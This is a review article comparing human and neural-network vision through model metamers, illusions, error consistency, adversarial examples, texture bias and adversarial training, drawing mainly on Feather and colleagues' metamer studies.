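# Model metamers and shared visual illusions as tests of whether people and neural networks represent the world alike

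## What metamers and illusions reveal about a visual system

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response in a given visual system. Visual illusions are stimuli that people see differently from how they physically are. Vision scientists have long used both to work out which parts of an image the eye and brain keep and which they discard. Researchers now also use them to test artificial neural networks, the programs behind most image recognition. They want to know whether a network that names objects as accurately as a person also represents images in a similar way.

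### How a network turns an image into activations

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel if the image is grey and three if it is in colour. The network processes these numbers in a series of steps. Each step computes many weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple rule to each sum, often replacing negative values with zero. The results, called activations, become the input to the next step. A *stage* is a layer of the network, or a block of layers, at which a researcher can read the activations. An image's *representation* at a stage is the pattern of activations it produces there. In a brain, a representation is a pattern of neural activity. In a network that classifies images, the last stage has one number per category, and the category with the highest number is the label.

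Two photographs of the same dog, one in sunlight from the front and one in shade from the side, may share almost no pixel values. To label both "dog", a network must discard the difference at some stage. An *invariance* is a change to the input that leaves the representation at some stage the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that object recognition often needs invariance to pose and to the direction of the light. Speech recognition needs invariance to the speaker's identity and to the melody of the sentence. Training plausibly produces such invariances, since a network without them would get labels wrong. But the labels only partly determine which invariances a network learns, so it can also become invariant to changes that matter to people, as long as this doesn't reduce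 its accuracy on the training pictures.

For example, a model stage might take an image of three pixels, a, b and c, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and keep only two numbers, the sum a + b and the value c. The images (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both become (1.0, 0.5), so the model cannot distinguish them, although a person sees a sharp edge in the first and plain grey in the second. Every image of the form (0.5 + t, 0.5 − t, 0.5) gives the same output, so the stage is invariant to any shift of brightness between a and b.

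No later stage can recover the lost information. If the next stage adds its two inputs together, it outputs 1.5 for both images, and also for (0.2, 0.3, 1.0), which the earlier stage had kept separate. Feather and colleagues note that in a network where information flows only forwards, invariance can grow from one stage to the next but never shrink. But a network can discard information and still do its task. If the task is to report the total brightness of the three pixels, the final sum is enough.

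### Metamers in human vision

Colour vision is the classic example of how the human eye discards information. Light reaches the eye as a spectrum, a distribution of energy across wavelengths. Each cone cell in the retina responds to the total energy over a broad range of wavelengths, weighted by its own sensitivity. Most people have three types of cone, so the eye reduces the whole spectrum to three numbers. Two lights with quite different spectra can produce the same three numbers, and they then look identical because the brain has no other information to distinguish them. Such lights are *human metamers*, physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. Colour screens rely on this to imitate most colours by mixing red, green and blue light.

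Behavioural evidence about colour vision came long before the anatomy. Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, recount that Isaac Newton noticed that a mixture of wavelengths could match the colour of a single one. Such matches were instrumental in developing the Young–Helmholtz theory, which holds that the visual system projects light onto three dimensions. More than a century later, experiments revealed the three classes of cone. People's reports of "same" and "different" had therefore been enough to infer something about the inside of the eye before anyone could examine it. Broderick and colleagues also note that colour matches predict which lights will look identical, but not how different two other lights will look.

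Vision scientists have since extended metamers beyond colour. Away from the centre of gaze, the visual system appears to average image features over windows that widen with distance from the centre, so distortions there can go unnoticed. *The Visual N1 Is Sensitive to Deviations from Natural Texture Appearance* summarises work in which Freeman and Simoncelli synthesised images that matched a natural scene only in its texture statistics within such windows. People could not tell these images from the original when the windows were about the size of the regions that cells in V2, an early visual area of the cortex, respond to. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* (Wallis, Funke and colleagues, 2019) challenged that result and argued that a picture's content matters more than a fixed ratio of window size to distance from the centre of gaze.

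The necessary window size also depends on which features are matched. When Broderick and colleagues matched only average brightness, the windows had to be about a quarter as large as when they also matched the strength of light–dark variation at each scale and orientation. People also noticed smaller discrepancies when they compared a synthetic image with the natural original than when they compared two synthetic images, so whether two images count as metamers depends partly on how the experimenter tests them. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) report in *MAME* that researchers have also used the approach in hearing and touch.

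### Illusions, and why errors are informative

*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a *visual illusion* as a mismatch between a stimulus's physical properties and the way people perceive it. *The Müller-Lyer illusion as seen by an artificial neural network* (García-Garibay and de Lafuente, 2015) includes two of the best-known examples. In simultaneous contrast, a uniformly grey bar looks lighter where its background is dark. In the Müller-Lyer figure, a horizontal line that ends in arrowheads looks shorter than an equally long line that ends in arrow tails. There are also motion illusions, such as the "rotating snakes", a printed pattern of rings that seems to turn.

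Vision scientists have long argued about the status of illusions. Illusions can look like marginal curiosities when treated as plain errors, as *From perceptual organization to visual illusions and back* describes, but they also attract researchers who want to know how the visual system processes light. Sun and Dekel (2021), in *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid*, report a widespread view that perception is a kind of statistical inference and that many illusions reflect its assumptions. Simultaneous contrast fits this view well. The visual system judges brightness relative to the surroundings, which keeps a surface's appearance stable as the lighting changes. This rule usually works, so people notice it only in figures where it gives the wrong answer.

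Errors can reveal more than correct answers about how a visual system works. A person and a program that counts pixels will both judge two plain lines of equal length to be equal, but their agreement reveals almost nothing about how either reached the answer. If we add arrowheads to one line and arrow tails to the other, the person misjudges the lengths in a particular direction, while the program still gets them right.

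Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this into a measure. If two observers get proportions p₁ and p₂ of a set of images right, and their errors are unrelated, they will still both be right or both be wrong on a proportion p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the images. For two observers who are each right 95% of the time, that comes to 90.5%. Raw agreement therefore looks impressive whatever the two are doing. *Error consistency* is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

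κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means no more overlap than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that the two observers fail on exactly the same images. If our two observers agreed on 95% of images, κ would be about 0.47.

Even a high value would not prove that the two work alike, because different processes can produce the same output. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which sort a list in very different ways but return the same result. Different outputs do show that something inside differs, either the representations or the way the system turns them into answers. A shared illusion is better evidence of likeness than a shared correct answer, because fewer kinds of system would produce it, but it is still evidence from outputs.

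### Three kinds of mismatch

People and networks can differ in at least three ways. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) described two of them in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, arguing that deep networks are too invariant to changes that matter for the task and too sensitive to changes that don't.

**The model merges what people separate.** The three-pixel stage does this, and so do full-sized networks. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered small colour photographs as heavily as possible while keeping a network's answer the same. The changes were about as large as the image content itself and turned the objects into coloured noise, yet the network still gave the original label every time with nearly full confidence. A second, separately trained network, used as a rough stand-in for a human viewer, named only 48.5% of the most heavily altered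 images correctly. Random noise of the same magnitude lowered its accuracy to about 15%, so the altered images still held more usable content than images with random noise. The direct human evidence is limited to a five-person pilot, which also found a gap. Borji's images only have to produce the same final answer as the original. *Model metamers* meet a stricter requirement, because researchers synthesise them to match a natural image's activations at a chosen stage. Feather and colleagues found that people often could not recognise metamers matched at a late stage.

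**A model can respond differently to inputs that look the same to people.** An *adversarial example* is an input changed so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to change a model's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by searching for the small perturbation that most increased a network's error. In an example from *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a picture of a panda can look untouched to a person but no longer be classified as "panda".

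*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes an explanation for how tiny changes to an image can change a network's answer. Suppose a network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Raising each value by a tiny amount ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative, increases the sum by ε × m × n. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixel values, even though each value changes by only ε. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the sum grows by about 0.0002 for three pixel values and by about 10.5 for the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image. Goodfellow and colleagues used a change of 0.007 to alter the answer of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, on a photograph that looked the same to people afterwards.

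People and neural networks both misclassify pictures, but they tend to make different errors. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time, on pictures such as line drawings and silhouettes. The networks' errors overlapped with one another even more than people's did. But error consistency, which measures whether two classifiers fail on the same pictures, was close to zero between networks and people for line drawings and for images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

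Later models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Comparisons of models with people on *LAION-C*, a 2025 test set of distorted images, gave values between 0.15 and 0.45. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted distorted images by how hard people found them, so that blurred and low-contrast images could be compared on one scale. On moderately hard images, several models often chose the same wrong label as a person when both were wrong, nearly matching the agreement between people. Overall, however, people agreed with one another about errors more than any model agreed with people. Models that take both images and text were the most consistently human-like of those tested.

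### Representational alignment

All three mismatches fall under the broader notion of *representational alignment*, the degree to which two systems represent the same inputs in the same way. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) illustrates poor alignment with an alchemist and a chemist, who represent the world so differently that one has trouble learning from the other. Researchers often measure alignment by listing how far apart each pair of images is in one system's representation, doing the same for the other system, and checking whether the two lists are correlated. In the three-pixel example, the distance between the edge and the plain grey is zero for the model and considerable for a person.

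People and networks can also be compared on real photographs by having both pick the odd one out of three. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, gave this task to people and several networks, using images from broadly different categories. One standard classifier matched the majority human choice 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, while people agreed with one another about 62% of the time. The classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After further training on simulated human judgements, it represented lizards as more similar to other animals, and its score rose to about 66%. Across a range of networks, the same training also improved most results on tasks that require learning a category from a single example.

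Whether a network represents the world as people do affects how far an overseer can trust checks on what an AI system does and why. The 2023 review by Muttenthaler and colleagues notes that good outputs in a test do not establish that outputs will stay good elsewhere. A system that groups lizards with fruit may pass many tests before the grouping matters. According to *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025), the main advantage of examining representations is that an overseer can check directly whether they match expectations. But the overseer has to describe the representations in human terms, and a label like "animal" will mislead if the network's category covers different things. The same paper warns that such methods mostly find concepts people already know to look for, that checking every activation pattern becomes vastly harder as systems grow, and that a concept which matches well may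 have little to do with how the system performs its task.

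## Metamers of image and sound networks that people cannot recognise

Most comparisons between people and neural networks use only the network's final answer, so they can't show at which stage the two diverge. They also require researchers to guess beforehand which changes to an image might matter, such as added noise or a small sideways shift. Researchers can make model metamers for any stage of a network without such a guess. The method goes back to *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019), which found that people could recognise metamers from the early layers of image and speech networks but not those from deep layers. The larger 2023 study by Feather and colleagues tested whether this finding held across different network designs and kinds of training.

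### Synthesising a metamer

The procedure begins with a natural input, such as a photograph of a bear. The researcher runs it through a trained network and records every activation at one chosen stage, which gives a long list of numbers, A. A second image starts as white noise, with each pixel value an independent random draw. Feather and colleagues drew the values from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a flat grey with faint speckle. They chose noise so that the starting image would not favour any kind of object. The noise produces its own activations at the same stage, A′, and the mismatch between the two lists is

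‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by the length of A expresses the mismatch as a fraction of the original activations, so 0.01 means an error of one per cent at any stage.

Making a metamer involves changing the image while the network's weights stay fixed, whereas ordinary training changes the weights to improve the network's answers. For each pixel, *gradient descent* calculates whether a slight increase in value would raise or lower the mismatch, and by how much. It then adjusts all the pixels a little to reduce the mismatch. Feather and colleagues ran 24,000 of these steps for each metamer. They capped the total change per step and halved the cap after every 3,000 steps, so the corrections became finer as the match improved.

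The stage in the earlier example reads three pixels, a, b and c, and keeps only a + b and c. It turns a natural image of (0.9, 0.3, 0.8), which has a sharp edge between its first two pixels, into (1.2, 0.8). A noise image of (0.52, 0.46, 0.55) gives (0.98, 0.55), a mismatch of about 23%. Raising a reduces the mismatch exactly as much as raising b, so each step of gradient descent changes both by the same amount, and the image ends at (0.63, 0.57, 0.80). The stage now gives the same output as for the natural image, but a and b still differ by only 0.06, as they did in the noise, and the sharp edge has not appeared. Similarly, in a full-sized network, gradient descent corrects only what affects the chosen stage, so noise tends to survive wherever the stage is insensitive to it.

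The rule that replaces negative values with zero makes it harder to generate metamers by gradient descent. Where a value is negative, a tiny change to the image leaves the output at zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate how to change the image. Many activations start at zero when the image is noise. Feather and colleagues therefore calculated the gradient at the matched layer as if the rule let negative values through, and left the rule unchanged everywhere else.

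Matching the activations at one stage also matches every later stage, including the label, because the later stages are computed only from those activations. Earlier stages can differ, and generally do. Some networks have shortcut connections, which carry activations around a group of layers and then rejoin the main path. A match inside such a group would leave the shortcut unmatched, so Feather and colleagues made metamers only at points where all the branches had rejoined.

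Gradient descent gets close to A but never reaches it exactly, so the study needed rules for when a match was good enough. One rule compared each match with chance. Feather and colleagues took a million random pairs of natural images, or of natural sounds, and measured how similar the activations were within each pair. They kept a metamer only if its similarity to its reference fell outside that distribution. It had to do so on three measures: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation (which uses only the rank order of the activations), and the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

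10 log₁₀ ( Σx² / Σ(x − y)² )

where x runs over the natural input's activations and y over the metamer's. The ratio is the mismatch from the formula above on a logarithmic scale. A mismatch of 10% comes to 20 decibels, and one of 1% to 40.

The network also had to give the metamer the same label as the natural input. For networks that don't produce labels, Feather and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top. Very few metamers passed the comparison with chance and then failed on the label, so the small error left at the matched stage seldom grew enough in later stages to change the label.

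### Why people name a category

The classical test of a metamer is whether people can tell it from the original. Feather and colleagues thought this too strict for networks. A person can use any part of the visual system to spot a difference, such as a slightly different brown in a dog's coat. A network trained only to name objects may not need the exact shade. It could share every invariance that people rely on when they name objects and still fail this test.

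They therefore used a *metamer recognition test*, in which they showed people the metamer on its own and asked what it was. If a stage ignores only what people also ignore when recognising a bear, a metamer of a bear photograph should still look like a bear. A network that fails this test would also fail the classical one, because anyone who can't recognise the bear in the metamer can easily tell the metamer from the photograph.

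Passing this test is necessary but far from sufficient for a network to represent images as people do. The metamers vary only what the network ignores, so the test won't reveal whether people ignore many other things that the network is sensitive to. Feather and colleagues give the extreme case of an *identity mapping*, a stage that copies its input. Its only metamer is the original photograph, which everyone recognises, so it passes the test even though copying a photograph does nothing to identify what is in it.

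The early stages of real networks come fairly close to this. They discard little, so their metamers look almost the same as the originals, and people's success in recognising them is weak evidence that the network represents the world as people do. A late-stage metamer that differs visibly from its original but that people still name correctly would be much better evidence, because the network would have discarded a good deal while keeping what people need for recognition.

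### Ten image networks and two speech networks

For the image experiments, Feather and colleagues chose 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle, knife and oven. Each participant saw each photograph only once, either in its natural form or as a metamer from one stage of one network. The image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 300, and the participant then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Guessing would give 6.25% correct.

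Because the participants worked online, the study screened them fairly strictly. Sixteen trials showed one of the icons itself, and the analysis excluded anyone who missed more than one of these. The online participants named natural photographs at least as accurately as people in an earlier laboratory version of the task, who got about 89% right.

Twenty-two people took part in the first experiment, which covered five standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These networks were among the best available models of the visual system when the experiments ran, ranking first, second, fourth, eleventh and fifty-ninth on a benchmark of how well a network's activations predict neural responses. A second experiment, with 21 people, covered five networks pretrained on larger datasets.

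People's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage in all ten networks and was close to chance at the latest stages. The networks recognised the metamers as accurately as the natural photographs, as intended. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise to people, and their wrong answers had no reliable pattern, such as mistaking bears for dogs.

Poor matching does not seem to explain why people could not recognise the metamers. No metamer reproduces the original activations exactly, but the correlations between the two sets of activations were generally close to 1, and people did not recognise the better-matched metamers more often.

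The design the study used most, ResNet50, dates from 2015, and AlexNet, which appears in several of the experiments, dates from 2012. Both are very different from the leading image models of 2026, and the results are direct evidence only about the networks tested.

The speech experiment used two networks trained to name the word in the middle of a two-second recording. Both begin with a fixed step that imitates the inner ear, turning the sound wave into a *cochleagram*, a picture of how much energy each frequency band carries from moment to moment. A convolutional network then processes this picture. Twenty participants listened to natural clips and metamers drawn from 400 recordings, each with a different target word, and typed their answer from a list of 793 words.

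People's recognition again dropped sharply for metamers from late stages, which sounded like noise, while the networks' own recognition stayed high. Listeners had 793 words to choose from, so the chance of a lucky guess was only about 0.13%. Guessing is easier in the image task, which has 16 options. Feather and colleagues note that people can score above chance on it even with severely distorted pictures, so a middling score for an image metamer may make the network seem more humanlike than it is.

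The same kinds of network often agree well with people on natural material. Feather and colleagues give examples from ordinary experiments on recognising objects, recognising speech, and judging a sound's location and pitch. They are not surprised that networks can match people on these tasks and still have metamers that people cannot recognise. A large network has far more adjustable weights than its training data can determine, so many different functions fit the data equally well. These functions can agree on photographs and recorded speech but differ on inputs unlike anything in the training set, which include most late-stage metamers.

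### Networks that learned without labels

Training on labels might explain why people couldn't recognise the metamers. Animals and children see very few labelled examples, while a standard network learns from over a million, and training it to sort pictures into fixed categories rewards it for discarding any information that doesn't help with the sorting. Feather and colleagues could test this explanation because their procedure needs only a network's activations, so it also works on networks that don't produce labels.

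They tested four *self-supervised* networks, which learn from images alone. Training adjusts the weights to make the network represent altered versions of the same photograph, such as different crops, similarly and versions of different photographs differently. Three of the networks had the ResNet50 design and one had a modified AlexNet design. Each was compared with a network of the same design that had learned from labels. Twenty-one people judged the metamers from the ResNet50 networks, and 23 judged those from the AlexNet networks.

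People did little better at recognising metamers of the self-supervised networks. Some of these networks had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition was still low there, and it approached chance at the final stages. So training with category labels can't be the whole explanation, and the cause may be something that supervised and self-supervised networks share. The result is more striking because self-supervised training is designed to produce invariance. It makes a network insensitive to changes the researchers chose, such as cropping, but evidently doesn't prevent other insensitivities from arising.

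### Texture bias as a rival explanation

Another candidate was *texture bias*, the tendency of image networks to identify objects by surface pattern where people go by shape. Researchers measure it by showing cue-conflict images, such as the aeroplane covered in elephant skin in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), and checking whether the answer is "aeroplane" (shape) or "elephant" (texture). Children aged four to six go by shape about 88% of the time.

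In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes texture as shape at a fine scale. Networks pick up on texture because many more pixels carry information about an object's surface than about its boundary, and because a network's first steps detect small local features.

Newer networks still show the bias. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a 2026 article, tested five top-performing networks on images in which only the outer contour gave the shape. The networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, so 44% of the answers that matched either cue followed texture. People named the shape correctly in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. The tasks differed, since the researchers told people which cue to use and gave the networks no such instruction.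 Even so, people's score for shape alone was higher than the networks' combined score of 62% for shape and texture.

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much broader comparison in *iScience* in 2026. They tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs and kinds of training, as Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes. Others kept the inner detail but lost the typical outline, either by showing only a texture such as fur or by filling the frame with many small objects. No network fully reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks did worse than people wherever the overall silhouette was the only clue.

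Researchers disagree about how to reduce texture bias. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the bias is built into convolutional networks that only pass information forwards, and that more data won't remove it. But the developmental-diet study more than doubled networks' preference for shape, compared with a network trained on sharp images throughout, by changing the training images over time roughly as a growing child's eyesight changes. This brought the networks close to the children's level. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) questions the forced choice between shape and texture, and proposes that human-like vision needs both local texture and the overall arrangement of parts.

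Texture bias could explain why people cannot recognise the metamers. A network stage that responds mainly to texture should be insensitive to how an object's parts are arranged, so its metamers might be patchworks of fur or metal that nobody can name. Feather and colleagues tested this with ResNet50 and AlexNet networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph keeps its shapes but takes its textures from a painting. Texture does not help predict the labels of these images, so a network trained on them has to rely more on shape.

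The metamers of these networks were as hard to recognise as those of the ordinary versions. Across 21 participants, the training made no detectable difference to how recognition changed from stage to stage (p = 0.98 for ResNet50 and 0.49 for AlexNet). Training on stylised images reduces texture bias but doesn't necessarily remove it, so the bias may still contribute. It can't be the main cause, though, because reducing it should then have made the metamers easier to recognise.

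The look of the metamers also fits the texture account poorly. A patch of bear fur would give a person some clue even without the outline, but in the McGovern Institute's *Study*, a news article about the experiments, Feather says the metamers have no interpretable features that a person could use to classify them. A network could therefore prefer shape almost as much as people do, and score well on cue-conflict images, but still fail the metamer test.

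### How much a failure rules out

A failed test shows that a stage has discarded something people need for the task, but it doesn't show that the brain lacks that stage's representation. For example, considerable evidence suggests that human hearing uses statistics of a sound averaged over time. Feather and colleagues found that speech metamers matched on such statistics were unrecognisable, which makes sense, because averaging over time loses the order of the sounds that make up a word. The brain can compute these averages and keep the order elsewhere.

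The procedure also finds only some of a stage's metamers. In the three-pixel example, every image of the form (0.6 + t, 0.6 − t, 0.8) is a metamer of the natural one. The natural image has t = 0.3, but a descent that starts from faint noise will nearly always end close to t = 0. In a large network, nobody knows how evenly the procedure samples the metamers.

One well-matched metamer that people can't recognise is enough to show that the network merges inputs that people separate, however the procedure found it. Comparisons between networks are less secure, since one network might look worse only because gradient descent leads more often to invariances that people don't share. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to think this happens, but they don't see how to rule it out fully.

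They also raise the possibility that brains don't build up invariances in this sense. A brain might keep a word and the voice that speaks it as separate directions in one representation, and read off whichever it needs. Similarly, a stage that kept a + b, a − b and c would lose nothing about the three pixels, and a later step could still report their total brightness. Such a system can give the same answer to many different inputs without representing them identically. If human perception works this way, the networks may go wrong by discarding so much information, and training them on several tasks at once might help, since each task would require information that the others don't.

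### Vision transformers

Many later image models are *vision transformers*. They cut a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, whereas a convolutional network first combines neighbouring pixels. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) made metamers of a vision transformer called ViT-B and of VGG19, an older convolutional network, by matching activations at about 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth. Metamers from the early layers were recognisable and those from the late layers were not, so the pattern found in the 2019 and 2023 studies also appears in a network with a rather different design.

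They also synthesised images that had to match several networks at once, by letting each network in turn guide gradient descent for a few steps. This was meant to remove invariances peculiar to one network while keeping those the task requires. The late-stage metamers became recognisable with a group of four convolutional networks, but not with four transformers, including ViT-B. Puzzlingly, the joint metamers of adversarially trained transformers looked natural but still scored low on recognisability.

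Lukas and colleagues, however, had no human participants. They counted a metamer as recognisable when a classifier gave it the same label as the original, and they judged its appearance with nine automatic measures of image quality. Feather and colleagues had found that other networks' success at recognising a metamer predicts people's success quite well, so classifiers are a reasonable stand-in. But people and classifiers might disagree about images that look natural and that classifiers can't name, and only testing people would settle this. All the networks in the 2025 study had also learned from ImageNet labels. The image encoders in many vision-language models instead learn by matching pictures with text, and Lukas and colleagues didn't test whether this gives them invariances closer to people's.

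## Which changes make metamers recognisable, and what other benchmarks miss

Neither training without labels nor reducing texture bias did much to make late-stage metamers recognisable. Feather and colleagues had more success with *adversarial training*, a method meant to stop small perturbations from changing a network's answers. They also found that the usual tests of image and speech networks mostly don't favour the same networks as the metamer test.

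### Training on adversarial examples

An ordinary training step shows a network a labelled photograph and adjusts the weights to raise the score of the correct label. Adversarial training first keeps the weights fixed and searches for a small perturbation of the photograph that pushes the network away from the correct label. It then adds this perturbation to the photograph and adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered photograph its original label. The best perturbation depends on the current weights, so every step needs a new search.

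A size limit keeps the perturbation too small to change what the picture shows. For some networks in the study, the limit applied to each pixel value separately, for example 4/255 of the brightness range. For others, it applied to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A length of 3, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

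Researchers still debate why adversarial training makes networks more robust. One possible reason builds on Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a network's output. Adversarial training makes faint cues unreliable, so the network may come to depend on features that a small perturbation can't imitate.

Adversarial training trains a network to give the same output despite small changes that people also ignore, so it adds invariances that people have. Unrecognisable metamers come from invariances that people lack. Adding the first kind doesn't necessarily remove the second, so it wasn't obvious that adversarial training would help with metamers.

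Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained image networks, with 20 people judging the ResNet50 versions and another 20 judging the AlexNet versions. People recognised the metamers of all five better than those of the standard network with the same design. Control networks trained on random perturbations of the same size showed no such benefit, so the improvement depends on the direction of the perturbations. But people still recognised late-stage metamers from every version less well than natural photographs, even though they had only 16 categories to choose from.

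Researchers can train a speech network with perturbations to either the sound wave or the cochleagram made from it. Perturbing the sound wave made the metamers more recognisable in four of five comparisons with a standard network, and made no detectable difference in the fifth (p = 0.59). Perturbing the cochleagram worked better in both designs tested. At least for sound, training a network to withstand perturbations one step after the input may therefore be more useful than training it to withstand perturbations to the input itself. Here too, many metamers from late network stages remained unrecognisable.

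### Robust networks with unrecognisable metamers

If robustness itself caused the improvement, more robust networks should have more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy on adversarial examples relative to accuracy on natural images. Across 26 image networks, robustness had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with people's recognition of final-stage metamers. Most of this correlation came from the gap between the adversarially trained networks and the rest, which generally scored lower on both measures. Such a gap produces a high correlation even if the measures are unrelated within each group. The 17 speech networks showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.63.

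The next comparison therefore used only adversarially trained networks, 25 from a well-known robustness benchmark. They varied considerably in both their robustness and the recognisability of their metamers, but the correlation between the two was only 0.31 and not significant (p = 0.099). With so few networks, a modest link is still possible, but a correlation of 0.31 would account for only about a tenth of the variation in rank.

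Two modified versions of AlexNet show this more directly. The first, LowpassAlexNet, reduces *aliasing*, a distortion that arises when a network shrinks an image by keeping only some of its values. If a stage keeps every second value, a striped row of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes 0, 0, 0, the same as a black row. The stripes are then a metamer of black for that stage, although a person can see them. If the stage first averages each value with its neighbour, the stripes become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, a grey, which is how fine stripes look to a person from far enough away. LowpassAlexNet smooths its activations in this way before shrinking them.

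The second version, VOneAlexNet, begins with a block modelled on V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The block contains fixed filters that respond to stripes of particular widths and orientations, and training adds random noise to their responses.

LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet were about equally robust to adversarial perturbations, and both were more robust than the standard AlexNet. But 20 people found LowpassAlexNet's metamers much easier to recognise than VOneAlexNet's. The gain came mainly at intermediate stages, with little at the final ones. Feather and colleagues consider this result consistent with the idea that biological vision avoids aliasing.

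To explain how robustness and shared invariances can come apart, Feather and colleagues describe four sets of images. For a photograph of a bear, the sets are:

- P, all the images that people call a bear
- P₀, the part of P that people can't tell from the photograph (its human metamers)
- N, all the images that the network calls a bear
- N₀, the part of N that gives the same activations as the photograph at a chosen stage (its model metamers)

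The network is fully robust for this photograph if P₀ lies inside N, meaning that no change too small for people to see alters the label. It passes the metamer test if N₀ lies inside P, meaning that people see a bear in every model metamer. Neither condition implies the other. A network whose last stage gives the same "bear" output for every image is fully robust for this photograph, but every image is then a metamer at that stage, including photographs of bicycles. A stage that copies its input has only recognisable metamers, but a fragile classifier built on top of it could still change its label after an invisible change.

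Networks can also be robust in the sense that they recognise objects in pictures unlike their training photographs, such as line drawings or silhouettes. Training on much larger datasets improves this kind of robustness. But across the 26 image networks, it did not correlate significantly with metamer recognition on either of two standard benchmarks (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17).

### Perturbations that sway people

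Adversarial perturbations can influence people too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people perturbed images for about 70 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two categories. When the categories were cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate than when the same perturbation was upside down. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an effect of 0.66 standard deviations for what appears to be the same experiment.

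People then had unlimited time to choose which of two perturbed versions of a picture looked more like, say, a cat. When no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, they made the intended choice 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that was not used to make the perturbations made the intended choice 85.3% of the time.

Adversarially trained networks produce far more effective perturbations. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used such perturbations to change about 90% of people's answers, and to steer people to a chosen category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. These perturbations were up to ten times as large as those used in the network's training, but equally large ones from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

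The evidence from conspicuous synthetic images is more disputed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate a network's labels for them, but *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options.

### Invariances peculiar to one network

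Networks could fail the metamer test because they all share some invariance that people lack, or because each has invariances of its own. Feather and colleagues tested this by giving each network's metamers to all the other networks for the same sense. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from the standard ResNet50 or metamers from self-supervised networks. They did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks and from the intermediate stages of LowpassAlexNet.

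People recognised a network's metamers about as well as other networks did, and the two success rates correlated strongly across 219 stages of image networks and 144 stages of speech networks. If the networks had shared their inhuman invariances, they would have recognised one another's metamers while people failed. Feather and colleagues infer that much of the discrepancy comes from *idiosyncratic invariances*, which are specific to one network and not required by the task. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these. Because the success rates correlate, researchers can screen a network's metamers with other networks before recruiting people.

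Suppose an image has three pixels with brightnesses a, b and c. A stage in one network outputs a + b and c, while a stage in another outputs a and b + c. Lowering a and raising b by the same amount leaves the first stage's output unchanged but alters the second's. Only the original image matches at both stages, because the two outputs together determine a, b and c.

This helps to explain why Lukas and colleagues obtained recognisable late-stage metamers by matching several convolutional networks at once. It also suggests some caution about the result, because matching many networks may leave less room for the image to change. When the networks were adversarially trained, the joint metamers looked almost like reconstructions of the original photograph. If the image had little room to change, its being recognisable is weak evidence that the remaining invariances are human ones.

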